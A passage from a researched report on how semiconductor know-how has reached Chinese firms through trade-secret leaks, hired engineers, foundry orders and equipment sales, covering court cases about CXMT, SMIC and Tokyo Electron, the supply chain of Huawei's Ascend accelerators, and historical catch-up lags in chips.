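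Samsung spent five years and 1.6 trillion won, well over $1 billion, on its 18 nm process, which it finished in 2016. CXMT, founded the same year, offered Samsung engineers at least twice their pay after tax. Prosecutors described Project Hefei, a CXMT plan to obtain Samsung's recipe by September 2016, hire key engineers by October, finish development in July 2017 and start making 10,000 wafers a month by August 2018 (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap*).

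CXMT's first recipe was poor, according to 채 (2026), in *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*. It improved after an engineer named Park arrived, who had worked on Samsung's 18 nm process. Investigators found that he had copied information about that process by hand onto 12 notebook pages. CXMT then quickly completed a recipe of 615 steps, whose order hardly changed afterwards. According to 이 (2026), in *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고*, prosecutors told the court that the recipe had grown from 536 steps after CXMT hired a specialist in ion implantation, which fires charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts. The specialist may have been Park.

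The notebook fit 615 steps on 12 pages, or about 51 a page, which leaves room for only the sequence and perhaps a few settings, so it was probably a partial copy. In 2022, investigators searching a server in a different case also found a presentation file with photographs of Samsung's recipe. The photographs are much better evidence than the jump in the number of steps, because an experienced new engineer could have added 79 steps honestly.

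Most of the defendants say they did not know of any stolen recipe, and that former Samsung engineers built the process from their combined experience and memory. One defendant, Jeon, who had spent 28 years at Samsung estimating equipment costs, argued at his first trial that engineers could reproduce a recipe from memory, but on appeal he said this was impossible. He also testified that he was "100 percent" certain the recipe was Samsung's. CXMT had ordered 1.5 trillion won of equipment at once in 2018, and he thought no company would do that without a proven recipe.

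Jeon's certainty deserves some caution. He was asking for a shorter sentence, and he told the court that he knew nothing about the 18 nm process because his experience at Samsung stopped at 40 nm. At a later hearing, when prosecutors asked about the added steps, he said he had only suspected a leak. The argument about spending is reasonable, but a company with state backing might have taken the risk anyway.

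CXMT expected trouble. Its executives called Samsung "Yellow Mountain", and some Korean employees joined through a fertiliser company. Jeon confirmed that staff had instructions to send four hearts on WeChat if the authorities arrested them or barred them from travelling. This secrecy is consistent with theft, though CXMT might also have wanted to hide the hiring itself.

The case is still in the South Korean courts. Jeon was sentenced to seven years in prison in April 2026, and on 22 October the Seoul High Court reduced this to five because he had not worked directly on development and had testified in related trials. Kim, another former Samsung manager, who ran CXMT's first development team, was sentenced on appeal to six years and a fine of 200 million won. In February 2026 the Supreme Court sent his case back because the lower court had not ruled separately on acquiring, using and disclosing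 the secrets. Prosecutors charged three members of a later development team in October 2025, and they have since gone on trial. Park is in hiding in China, and Interpol has issued a red notice for him.

CXMT was slow even with the stolen recipe. 채 dates its mass production of 18 nm DRAM to 2023, seven years after Park filled his notebook and about five years later than Project Hefei had planned. Samsung had developed the process in only five years, but it already had factories and decades of practice, while CXMT began without basic laboratory facilities, according to Jeon. CXMT also announced in 2019 that it was producing memory on what it called a 19 nm process, so the stolen material may have started to help well before 2023.

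Estimates of the damage depend on how long CXMT would have taken without the recipe, which is unknown. Prosecutors put Samsung's lost sales at 5 trillion won for 2024 alone. CXMT has about 5 percent of the world DRAM market according to 유 (2026), in *‘수십조원 피해’ 메모리 기술 유출, 고작 징역 6년4개월… 국민 90% “처벌 강화해야”*, and 10 percent according to Tom's Hardware. If CXMT would have reached the same point on its own a year or two later, only part of Samsung's lost sales is due to the leak.

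### High-bandwidth memory

Samsung's 18 nm recipe could help CXMT make the DRAM dies for HBM, but not stack them. Epoch AI puts Chinese HBM two generations behind the leaders, so whatever CXMT has learned about stacking has not been enough to catch up.

In August 2026 the Seoul High Court upheld an 18-month sentence for a former SK Hynix employee who had passed trade secrets to Chinese companies while looking for a job, including at Huawei's chip unit HiSilicon (Wang, 2026, *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets*). The secrets concerned camera image sensors, not memory (The Express Tribune, 2026, *Former SK Hynix employee jailed for leaking information to a Chinese firm*). Some of the knowledge might still apply to memory, since makers of advanced image sensors also have to thin and bond wafers.

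In a 2024 case more directly related to yield, a South Korean court convicted another former SK Hynix employee, who had printed about 3,000 pages on solving process problems shortly before joining Huawei. The conviction does not establish that Huawei used the pages. In June 2026, an appeal court upheld prison terms for a researcher and accomplices who gave wafer-polishing technology to a Chinese company shortly after the researcher missed a promotion, as Seoul Shinmun (2026) reported. Chipmakers polish wafers flat many times during production, and a poorly polished surface can spoil the layers above it.

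### TSMC's disputes with SMIC

TSMC first sued SMIC in December 2003, three years after SMIC was founded. TSMC accused SMIC of hiring more than 100 TSMC employees and asking some of them to bring process secrets. In January 2005 SMIC agreed to pay $175 million over six years, and the two companies licensed patents to each other. TSMC sued again in 2006, alleging that SMIC was still using TSMC's secrets. After a California jury found against SMIC in November 2009, SMIC agreed to pay another $200 million and to give TSMC shares and warrants for about 10 percent of the company.

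Those lawsuits relied largely on documents, but a later suspicion of copying arose from a product. In 2022 TechInsights took apart a Chinese bitcoin-mining chip, found that SMIC had made it on a 7 nm process, and said the process looked like a close copy of TSMC's. The chip was weak evidence that SMIC could make much larger accelerator dies at a reasonable cost. It measured only about 20 square millimetres, and at a defect density of 0.26 per square centimetre, 95 percent of dies that size would work.

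As with Samsung's earlier chips, theft could explain the resemblance, but so could the work of Liang Mong-song and other former TSMC engineers, lawful teardowns, and shared toolmakers. A foundry that comes second also has a commercial reason to match the leader's dimensions, because customers can then move their designs to it with less work.

A resemblance is stronger evidence of theft the less likely it would be without theft. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that SMIC stole the process, and expects a match this close in 90 percent of cases with theft and 60 percent without. The match raises the probability of theft from 50 percent to 60. Copied typing errors, which TSMC alleged in its 2006 lawsuit, are much stronger evidence. If they turned up in half of all thefts and in one honest case in a thousand, finding them would raise the probability from 50 percent to 99.8. These percentages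 are invented, but the typing errors would be the stronger evidence with any plausible ones.

### The 21 documents

In July 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged a former TSMC deputy manager with copying 21 documents on manufacturing processes and materials for use in China. They are seeking seven years in prison. The case is Taiwan's first prosecution over an attempt to take "national core" technology to China, according to Liu, in *Ex-TSMC worker indicted for alleged trade secret theft*.

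The allegations stem from a plan, made in 2023 and early 2024, to found a company in China that would analyse chip materials and recruit Taiwanese engineers. Prosecutors say that the deputy manager's partner was a recruiter working for a department of the Chinese military, and that the deputy manager copied the documents to impress Chinese investors and advisers. The recruiter died during the investigation, so the court will not hear his account.

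Prosecutors said TSMC noticed irregularities and recovered every copy before any technology reached China (Hsieh and Kao, 2026, *Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China*). But the deputy manager had allegedly taken the documents home to study, and TSMC could not recover what he remembered. The 21 documents are a small part of the knowledge needed to run a process with hundreds of steps, though they might have been enough to convince investors.

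*Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case* (Chen, 2026) reports that prosecutors charged four former TSMC employees, but Liu and the Focus Taiwan report by Hsieh and Kao describe one defendant. The number four may come from the three suspects and one witness whom investigators questioned in May.

### TSMC's 2 nm files and Tokyo Electron

Taiwan's heaviest sentences so far for leaking chipmaking processes came from a leak to Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells machines to TSMC. Chen Li-ming worked on yield at TSMC before joining the marketing division of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. From August 2023 he repeatedly asked former colleagues to open internal files on their work laptops, and photographed the screens with his phone, according to 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026). Another TSMC engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, used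 a colleague's login without the colleague's knowledge to get into a database, and sent Chen Li-ming photographs of what he found.

The files covered TSMC's 2 nm process and experimental results, including secrets about etching machines. Prosecutors said the aim was to let Tokyo Electron evaluate and improve its machines and so win more orders from TSMC. The judge found that Chen Li-ming mainly wanted to improve his performance at work (WOKV's *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years*).

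In April 2026 the court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison and Chen Wei-chieh to six. The two colleagues who had opened files received sentences of three years and two years. A Tokyo Electron employee accused of destroying evidence received a ten-month suspended sentence. The court also fined the subsidiary NT$150 million (about $4.8 million), but the Taipei Times reported that it could avoid the fine by paying NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury. The subsidiary decided not to appeal (Lee, *Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit says it will not appeal ruling*, 2026). On 30 July the Supreme Court rejected the appeals of Chen Li-ming and Chen Wei-chieh, making their sentences final (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*, 2026).

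The photographs reached a Tokyo Electron employee, but it is less clear how far they spread within the company. Tokyo Electron says that neither the court nor its own inquiry found that the organisation was involved, and that it has no evidence of 2 nm technology reaching third parties. However, *3 men, Tokyo Electron Taiwan indicted over new TSMC trade secret theft* (Hsieh and Wu, 2026) reports that prosecutors found other TSMC secrets, about 14 nm technology, in the cloud storage of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary.

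Nothing in the case suggests that the files went to China, and SMIC could not have done much with a 2 nm recipe anyway, because it has no EUV machines. But if Tokyo Electron had used TSMC's results to improve an etching machine, every chipmaker that bought the machine would have gained a little without seeing the files.

### Know-how that comes with equipment

A toolmaker's engineers install each machine, adjust it until it meets the specification, supply starting settings, train the operators and help when something goes wrong. The buyer therefore gets know-how for one kind of step with each machine, and gets it legally if the sale is legal. The buyer still has to work out how to combine that step with several hundred others and work to raise its own yield.

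In February 2026 the American toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252.5 million to settle allegations by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that it had exported ion implanters to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC without licences. BIS counted 56 shipments or attempted shipments between November 2020 and July 2022, worth about $126 million, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026). The company partly built the machines in the United States and sent them to its South Korean subsidiary, which finished and tested them before shipping them to China. Applied Materials argued that this work made the machines foreign products. BIS disagreed because production had begun in the United States and the South Korean stage used few or no foreign parts sent from elsewhere.

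The penalty was twice the value of the sales, the legal maximum. That makes the reported figure of $1 billion for TSMC's dealings with Sophgo seem more plausible than the smaller settlements with Seagate and Bosch would suggest. Applied Materials must also conduct two internal audits and could lose its export privileges for three years if it breaks the terms. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their own investigations without action.

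These implanters were a small part of the equipment China obtained from abroad. Even at $10 million each, a low price for such a machine, the roughly 180 DUV machines it imported between 2021 and 2024 would have cost $1.8 billion, 14 times the value of the disputed implanters. Lawful sales have therefore probably brought more know-how to Chinese factories than this unlicensed trade did. A fine also doesn't remove equipment that has already been delivered. Implanters can run for decades, so any that reached SMIC in 2021 could still be processing wafers, and their operators have had five years to learn how to use them.

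## Comparing the channels in one product line: Huawei's Ascend

Huawei's Ascend accelerators have depended on several of the transfers described so far, since they have contained dies from TSMC and SMIC and memory from South Korea. An analyst can ask where each part came from and see what Huawei did when the supply stopped.

The evidence supports different verdicts for different parts. Teardowns, courts or official records document some transfers. Others are plausible but unproved, because the case for them rests only on a motive, an opportunity and some indirect evidence. Some parts are best explained as Huawei's own engineering, but that conclusion also needs evidence, such as a dated publication.

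| | 910 (2019) | 910B (2022) | 910C (2024) | 950 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Huawei's DaVinci | DaVinci, revised | Same as the 910B | DaVinci with SIMT added |
| Compute dies | One, from TSMC | One, from SMIC or TSMC | Two, from TSMC or SMIC | Two, probably from SMIC |
| Memory | Four stacks of foreign HBM | Up to four stacks of foreign HBM | Eight stacks, from Samsung or SK Hynix | 950PR: slower memory, probably Chinese. 950DT: HBM from an unnamed maker |

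### Architecture and software

*DaVinci* (Liao, Tu and colleagues, 2019) presented Huawei's design for the original 910. Each of the chip's 32 cores had a matrix unit, called a cube, that multiplied two 16-by-16 tables of numbers in one clock cycle. This took 8,192 operations (16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 multiplications and as many additions). A smaller vector unit did most of the other arithmetic. Nvidia's V100 had hundreds of much smaller matrix units and ran thousands of threads at once. Each 910 core ran a single thread, and the programmer had to specify which operations could overlap. These differences count against the idea that Huawei copied an Nvidia design.

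The same cube appears in later chips. CSET calculates the 910B's speed from 8,704 operations per core per cycle, which is 8,192 for the cube plus 256 for each of two vector units. This means Huawei kept the cube and added a second vector unit. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) lists 24 cubes and 48 vector units on each die of the 910C, which is also two vector units per cube. According to *NeutronSparse* (2026), Huawei also gave the cubes and vector units separate controls and removed the direct path between them. Peddie writes in *Huawei's Ascend 950 AI processor* that the 950DT still uses DaVinci.

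The Ascend's architecture has changed gradually and visibly over seven years, which is good evidence that Huawei develops it itself. The clearest borrowing is SIMT, which was never secret. Huawei could still have had help from a hired engineer or a stolen document, but no public evidence links the Ascend to a stolen accelerator design.

CANN's origins are also mixed but mostly lawful. The 2019 slides show it beneath two open-source American frameworks, PyTorch and TensorFlow, and Huawei's own MindSpore.

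### Dies from two foundries

TSMC made the original 910 legally, on a process that TechInsights' *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis* identifies as N7+, a 7 nm-class process with some EUV steps. The 910B took at least two years to appear in technical documents after the United States cut Huawei off in 2020. Its best version was rated at 400 teraflops, compared with 320 for the best 910. CSET found that Huawei had included the vector units in the new rating but not in the old one. Including them would raise the older chip's rating to 340, so the real gain was about 18 percent.

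CSET noticed that the 910B had fewer working cores than the 910 and suggested that Huawei might have either switched off faulty cores on a die of similar size or designed a smaller die. Die photographs in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* fit neither explanation, because the 910B's die appears to have only 25 cores but covers 665 square millimetres, while the 910's die had 32 cores in 456.

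Tom's Hardware thought the die probably grew because SMIC packed transistors less densely. That may be part of it, but Epoch AI gives about the same size for the 910C's dies, many of which came from TSMC. Design changes probably explain much of the growth, as Huawei had added vector units and increased the largest on-chip cache from 32 to 192 megabytes. Huawei presumably also had to produce a separate layout for each foundry, which is a lot of engineering work.

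The dies that TSMC made for Huawei through Sophgo are the best-documented transfer in the Ascend line. TrendForce cites a report by the think tank CSIS that put the number at over 2 million, while the research firm SemiAnalysis counts 2.9 million. These dies may have allowed Huawei to build the 910C in its final form. CSET found early documents that listed 50 cores for the chip and later ones that listed 24, but the 910C that Huawei shipped has 48 across two dies. A shortage of good dies that ended when TSMC's arrived could explain these changes, though the documents contain no reason for them.

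### Memory, packaging and networks

Most of the foreign memory came through open sales. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that China obtained 13 million stacks of HBM, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in the month between the announcement of US controls in December 2024 and when they took full effect. Patel and colleagues say more HBM then reached China attached to chips that did not work, from which a buyer could remove the memory and reuse it.

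Packaging is harder to attribute. Huawei's 2019 slides show a package of eight dies, including two blanks that only keep the structure mechanically even, but do not name the company that assembled it. Epoch AI counts packaging among China's strengths and names Tongfu as one of the country's experienced firms. Tongfu's AMD licence could have brought some American know-how into Ascend packages, but there is no public evidence that Tongfu used it for Huawei.

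The large systems are mainly Huawei's own engineering. CloudMatrix 384 connects 48 servers, each with eight 910Cs, using copper within each rack and optical links between racks. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes how any chip can read or write the memory of any other. According to *Ascend 910*, Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of the underlying systems by September 2026, up from 300 a year earlier. Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC made the network switches for shell companies, along with a 5 nm Huawei server processor. This is plausible given the Sophgo orders, but unproved. If they are right, Huawei designed the network but could not have built it at this quality using only Chinese factories.

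### The 950 as a test

By 2026 Huawei was running out of TSMC dies and Samsung memory. The 950's two compute dies are about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 in the 910C, and the 950PR has half the 910C's memory bandwidth. These reductions suggest that buying the parts had not taught Chinese companies to make equivalents.

Total silicon area for computing fell by 40 percent, but total processing performance, the measure used in US export rules, fell by only a third, so the 950 delivers about 11 percent more performance per square millimetre. This slightly overstates the improvement if Huawei moved some input and output circuits to separate dies, as a purported photograph of the 950PR suggests.

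Huawei also gets far more computing power from each wafer with the smaller die. A wafer that fits about 80 of the larger dies fits 143 of the smaller. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, the illustrative rate used earlier for phone chips, about 18 percent of the larger dies and 35 percent of the smaller would work, leaving 14 and 50 good dies respectively. Each smaller die has two-thirds of the performance of a larger one, so the wafer would provide about 2.4 times as much computing power. Huawei's architects therefore reduced the effect of SMIC's lower yield compared with TSMC's by designing a smaller die.

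They dealt with the memory shortage in a similar way. The 950PR is for prefill, the stage in which a model processes a prompt. The chip handles many words at once during prefill, so memory bandwidth matters less than when the model generates its answer. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models and expected Huawei to make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI now estimates 1.5 million, half of them 950PRs.

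The test is less clear for the 950DT, which has more bandwidth than the 910C. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reports that a 1 billion yuan ($150 million) cluster of these chips began operating in November 2026. Huawei calls the memory its own but has not disclosed who makes it. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT has begun producing HBM3E in small quantities. However, Downing (2026) found in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes both Chinese and smuggled HBM stacks.

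A teardown of several 950DTs could settle where the memory came from. Chinese-made stacks would mean that China had learned a good deal about HBM since the 910C, while South Korean ones would mean that Huawei still depended on imports for its best chip. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that Huawei will present a design with twice the data-pin density of its rivals' current products. That would be evidence of design skill, but it wouldn't show that a Chinese factory can make the memory at a good yield.

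Chinese-made parts can also rely on foreign know-how further up the supply chain. If CXMT supplies the 950PR's memory, Samsung's leaked recipe may have helped Huawei indirectly, though CXMT may have used a newer process. SMIC's dies depend partly on the work of former TSMC engineers and on foreign machines. SemiAnalysis notes that SMIC and CXMT still import chemicals and materials that only one foreign supplier makes.

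### The channels compared

The times in this table come from the cases and worked examples in earlier sections. They are rough, and most apply only if nothing else is holding the recipient back.

| Channel | What it transfers | Time saved | How fast the gain fades | What the recipient must already have | How easy it is to detect | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teardown | Visible structure and materials | Months, or about a year for a whole copy | Within a generation or two | A laboratory and a design team | Very hard | No |
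| Stolen design files | One design in detail | None to 3.5 years | Quickly for layouts, slowly for methods | Designers and a suitable foundry | Copying leaves logs, but use is hard to prove | No |
| Hired engineers | Tacit skill and knowledge of past failures | Possibly several years | Slowly | Equipment and a team to train | Moves are visible, but what people pass on is not | Hardly, once they have trained others |
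| Design tools, licensed designs and software | The means to design, check and program chips | Possibly years, but unmeasured | With each new process or memory standard | Designers and a foundry's PDK | Easy from sales records, unless the buyer uses an alias | Partly, because updates stop but old copies remain |
| Foreign foundries and stockpiled parts | Finished dies and memory | Over a year of SMIC's capacity in Huawei's case | When the stock runs out | A finished design and a packaging line | Fairly easy with a teardown | Yes for future supplies, no for delivered parts |
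| Process leaks | Steps, settings and sometimes causes of defects | Unknown, even for CXMT | Slowly, while the process stays in use | A factory with similar machines | Hard, and often years late | No |

Export controls work best against foundry orders and parts, because the recipient keeps needing new deliveries. They can do little about a skill that engineers have already taught their colleagues. To limit the spread of tacit skill, a government therefore has to act before engineers move, while even a late ban on memory or dies can still reduce the recipient's output.

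### How channels combine

A follower has to solve several problems before it can ship an accelerator, and the ship date depends on the one that takes longest. Suppose it works on them in parallel and needs two years for the design, four for the manufacturing process and five for the memory, so it ships after five years. A leaked recipe that cuts the process to two years saves no time, because the memory still takes five. A stockpile of foreign memory saves one year, because the process then takes longest. The recipe and the stockpile together save three years, because the design and the process then take two years each.

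Huawei's 910C shows the same effect in numbers of chips. If D is the supply of working dies and H the supply of memory stacks, the most it can make before packaging losses is

N = min(D / 2, H / 8)

Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million memory stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 chips, while Chinese foundries could have supplied dies for over 5 million chips. In that case, more dies from TSMC would have been useless without more memory.

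One channel can also make information from another easier to use. In the Shenzhen EUV project, the ASML veterans could presumably explain which dimensions of a dismantled part were critical and how to realign it. The veterans, in turn, had machines to test and to use in teaching the graduates.

CXMT used even more channels. Patel and colleagues report that it hired engineers from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, while Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron taught it parts of the process. A toolmaker can explain how to etch a hole, but CXMT would have learned from the Samsung recipe where that step belonged among hundreds of others. The hired engineers could help when the steps did not work together.

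Huawei seems to be trying a similar combination with SiCarrier, a company it created to copy foreign chipmaking machines. Patel and colleagues say Huawei has bought over $9 billion worth of tools, some to use in its own factories and some to reverse-engineer. No public evidence shows that SiCarrier's copies have made Ascend dies.

### Could a hidden channel matter more?

The foundry channel has the best evidence partly because analysts can recognise a TSMC die under a microscope but cannot detect a former TSMC engineer's advice that way. Hiring or process leaks could have helped Huawei's suppliers far more than the Sophgo orders helped Huawei, and the public record might look the same.

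Huawei's response to losing access to foreign parts gives a partial answer, because it can be observed even when secret transfers go undetected. After 2020 Huawei needed at least two years to bring out a slightly faster chip, and in 2026 it accepted smaller dies and slower memory. China's requests in trade talks offer similar evidence. Patel and colleagues report that Chinese officials asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for access to TSMC or lithography machines. If secret transfers had already given Chinese factories enough know-how to make HBM in volume, officials would have had less reason to ask.

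This evidence puts an upper limit on how much hidden channels can have contributed to manufacturing so far. It is much weaker evidence about chip design, where Huawei has no comparable shortage that would expose a gap in its knowledge. We also can't tell from it how far behind SMIC and CXMT would be without hired engineers and leaked recipes.

SMIC's latest process, N+3, suggests that the company did a substantial part of the work itself. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) report in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* that N+3 matches the density of TSMC's N6 by using older DUV machines to print each fine pattern in several passes. Its closest wires are 32.5 nanometres apart, centre to centre, compared with 36 in Intel's newest processors. SMIC could not have learned to print those layers with DUV from the recipe of a foundry that used EUV for them, though former TSMC engineers may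 still have helped it develop the method.

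## How long earlier chip leads lasted

SMIC's N+3 process reached a density that TSMC had achieved five or six years earlier. One way to judge whether such a lag is likely to shrink is to look at how long followers have taken to catch up in the past, both in industry generally and in chips.

### How soon rivals imitate a product

In the 1980s the economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American companies how quickly information leaked to their competitors. He found that rivals generally knew within 12 to 18 months that a company had decided to develop a product, and within about a year knew in detail how a new product or process worked.

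An earlier survey, summarised in Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, covered 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery, and counted only legal imitation. On average, imitators spent 65 percent as much as the innovator and took 70 percent as long. But for about half of the products, the imitator needed either less than 40 percent of the innovator's time or more than 100 percent. For one product in seven, imitating cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had know-how from related products that its rivals lacked. Nobody had yet imitated 14 of the products, so the innovators estimated the cost and time of imitating them.

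These averages give a rough estimate of a rival's lag. Suppose the leader takes four years to develop a chip and a rival needs 70 percent as long, or 2.8 years. A rival that starts when it hears of the project, 15 months in, ships at almost the same time as the leader. One that waits until a year after launch, when the details have leaked, ships 3.8 years behind. Huawei's lag of three to four years is therefore about what Mansfield's figures imply for an ordinary company that waits to see the leader's product. However, Huawei cannot buy from the same suppliers as the leader, as Mansfield's companies mostly could.

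*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure how quickly ideas spread between American firms, and found a typical lag of 4.8 years for technology and 3.3 years for science. A citation shows only that a company knew of an idea, and manufacturing a technology takes much more than knowing about it.

### Learning in chip factories

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied how chipmakers' costs fall with experience, using quarterly shipment data from 32 companies for seven generations of DRAM between 1974 and 1992. Each time a company's accumulated experience doubled, its unit cost fell by about 20 percent. A company learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one, and it learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones.

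In simplified form, a company's unit cost is proportional to

E^(−0.32), where E = Q + 0.3 × (W − Q)

Here E is the company's experience, Q is its total output so far, and W is the world's. Suppose the leader has made 100 million chips and the only follower 10 million. The leader's experience is 103 million and the follower's is 40 million, so the follower's costs are 36 percent higher. If neither company learned anything from the other, the follower's costs would be 110 percent higher. Cutting a follower off from other companies' knowledge can therefore widen the cost gap considerably, even if it keeps its own factories.

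Irwin and Klenow had no cost data, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares. They also could not tell how knowledge spread between companies. It may have spread through joint ventures, job changes or conversations between engineers. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later study of DRAM, found weaker learning after allowing for companies that make several products.

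Researchers disagree about whether experience with one generation of chips helps with the next, which matters a lot for how long a lead lasts. Irwin and Klenow found that it helped substantially in only two of seven DRAM generations. Seven companies entered the market with the 64-kilobit generation and five left, which would be surprising if experience with the previous chip were essential. But Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found that learning carried over widely between generations of EPROM, another kind of memory chip.

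Foundries look more like Gruber's case. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) used data from 2004 to 2019 to estimate a learning rate of about 22 percent, and found that experience in one process also helps a foundry with its others. That favours TSMC, which has made a far larger number of advanced chips than SMIC. They also found strong learning across borders, but warn that companies can withhold technology from particular countries.

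*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes process improvements to deliberate work on yield rather than to higher output alone. It also finds that some of the knowledge is lost when a company moves a new process to another of its own plants. A rival abroad copying the process would presumably lose more.

### Has copying become harder?

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that advanced weapons are much harder to copy than they were a century ago. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and each added component creates more ways for parts to interfere with one another. An imitator therefore needs its own laboratories, suppliers and experienced engineers before it can use what it learns. More of the essential knowledge is also tacit, which limits what spies can steal.

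Gilli and Gilli draw their evidence from two cases. Imperial Germany quickly matched Britain's Dreadnought battleships, while China struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter despite extensive cyber espionage. The F-22 entered service in 2005 and China's J-20 in 2017, a lag of 12 years even if the two aircraft were equals, and Gilli and Gilli dispute that they were. In The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), they respond to the political scientist Robert Farley's objection that China was still ahead of every country except the United States in stealth.

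Like stealth fighters, accelerators are complex and depend on tacit knowledge. Gilli and Gilli also argue that a country's civilian industry no longer helps it much with advanced weapons, but this applies poorly to chips, because phone processors and accelerators are made with the same machines and many of the same skills. Huawei's phone business therefore gives SMIC useful practice.

### Soviet copies of Western chips

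The Soviet Union tried for about three decades to keep up in chips by copying Western ones. The historian Chris Miller recounts in *Chip War* (2022) that a Soviet student brought home an early Texas Instruments integrated circuit in the 1960s, and that the official in charge of microelectronics gave engineers three months to reproduce it. Later a KGB unit, Directorate T, collected Western designs and samples, while front companies bought machines restricted by CoCom, the Western export-control group. By the mid-1980s US intelligence believed the Soviets had obtained about 2,500 pieces of chipmaking equipment, covering nearly every stage of production.

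Soviet engineers copied several well-known American processors. Intel released the 8080 in 1974, and a Soviet computer was using a copy by 1979. The copy of the 8086, which Intel released in 1978, was not ready until 1985. A US government report that year estimated that the Soviet lag in microelectronics had fallen from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years. The government was campaigning for stricter controls, so it had a reason to stress how much theft had helped, but the dates of the two Intel copies roughly fit its estimate.

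The lag then stopped shrinking, partly because each copy was years out of date when it appeared. Soviet factories made simple chips in large numbers but had trouble producing advanced ones reliably. When a smuggled machine broke down, they often could not get spare parts or help from the manufacturer, and Soviet suppliers struggled to make chemicals pure enough for chipmaking. The factories also had few civilian customers. On Irwin and Klenow's figures, low output would have slowed their learning, and isolation would have limited what they learned from others.

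Gilli and Gilli give a similar example from outside the chip industry. Soviet spies learned how the US Navy made quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. In the early 1980s the Soviets illegally bought suitable machines from a Toshiba subsidiary in Japan, which made the stolen information far more useful.

### How Taiwan and South Korea caught up

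Taiwan started with a licence for chip technology, which a state research institute bought in 1976 from the American company RCA. RCA also trained the institute's engineers. The institute ran a pilot plant, improved the process at public expense and passed the technology to new companies, including TSMC in 1987. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments. TSMC took about three decades to pass Intel, with its 7 nm process in 2018.

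South Korea caught up faster in memory. In 1983, Samsung developed its first 64-kilobit DRAM, using a design licensed from Micron, about four years behind the leaders. By 1992, when it developed a 64-megabit chip, it was level with them or ahead. Samsung had hired Korean engineers from American companies and set up a laboratory in Silicon Valley. Goldberg and colleagues report that three South Korean conglomerates formed 22 technology alliances with foreign companies between 1983 and 1985.

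Both countries could also sell to the world's largest computer makers, which gave their chipmakers enough volume to learn from production. South Korea was also lucky that, under a 1986 trade agreement with the United States, Japan's government pressed its chipmakers to cut output. Irwin and Klenow estimate that this had about the same effect as a 25 percent rise in Japanese costs for two generations of DRAM. Higher prices would have helped Samsung just as it was building up production.

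Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had developed a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. China has tried to build one since the 1960s, often with policies similar to those of its neighbours. But US companies were willing to share technology with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which were American allies. China also had less to offer foreign companies until the 2010s, because most of the chips it bought went into products for export. It was behind well before the United States tightened its controls, so the controls cannot explain the whole lag.

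### China's lag by generation

The table compares the start of volume production, except where it says otherwise.

| Generation | Leader | Chinese company | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14/16 nm logic | TSMC, 2015 | SMIC, late 2019 | 4 years |
| 7 nm logic | TSMC, 2018 | SMIC, 2021 for a small mining chip, 2023 for a phone processor | 3 to 5 years |
| Logic with about 113 million transistors per mm² | TSMC, 2019–2020 | SMIC (N+3), late 2025 | 5 to 6 years |
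| HBM2 | Samsung, 2016 | CXMT, 2024, according to press reports | 8 years, if the reports are right |
| HBM3 | SK Hynix, 2022 | None confirmed in volume | At least 4 years |
| HBM3E | SK Hynix, 2024 | CXMT, small quantities in 2026 | More than 2 years |
| HBM4 | SK Hynix and Samsung, 2026 | None | Not yet known |

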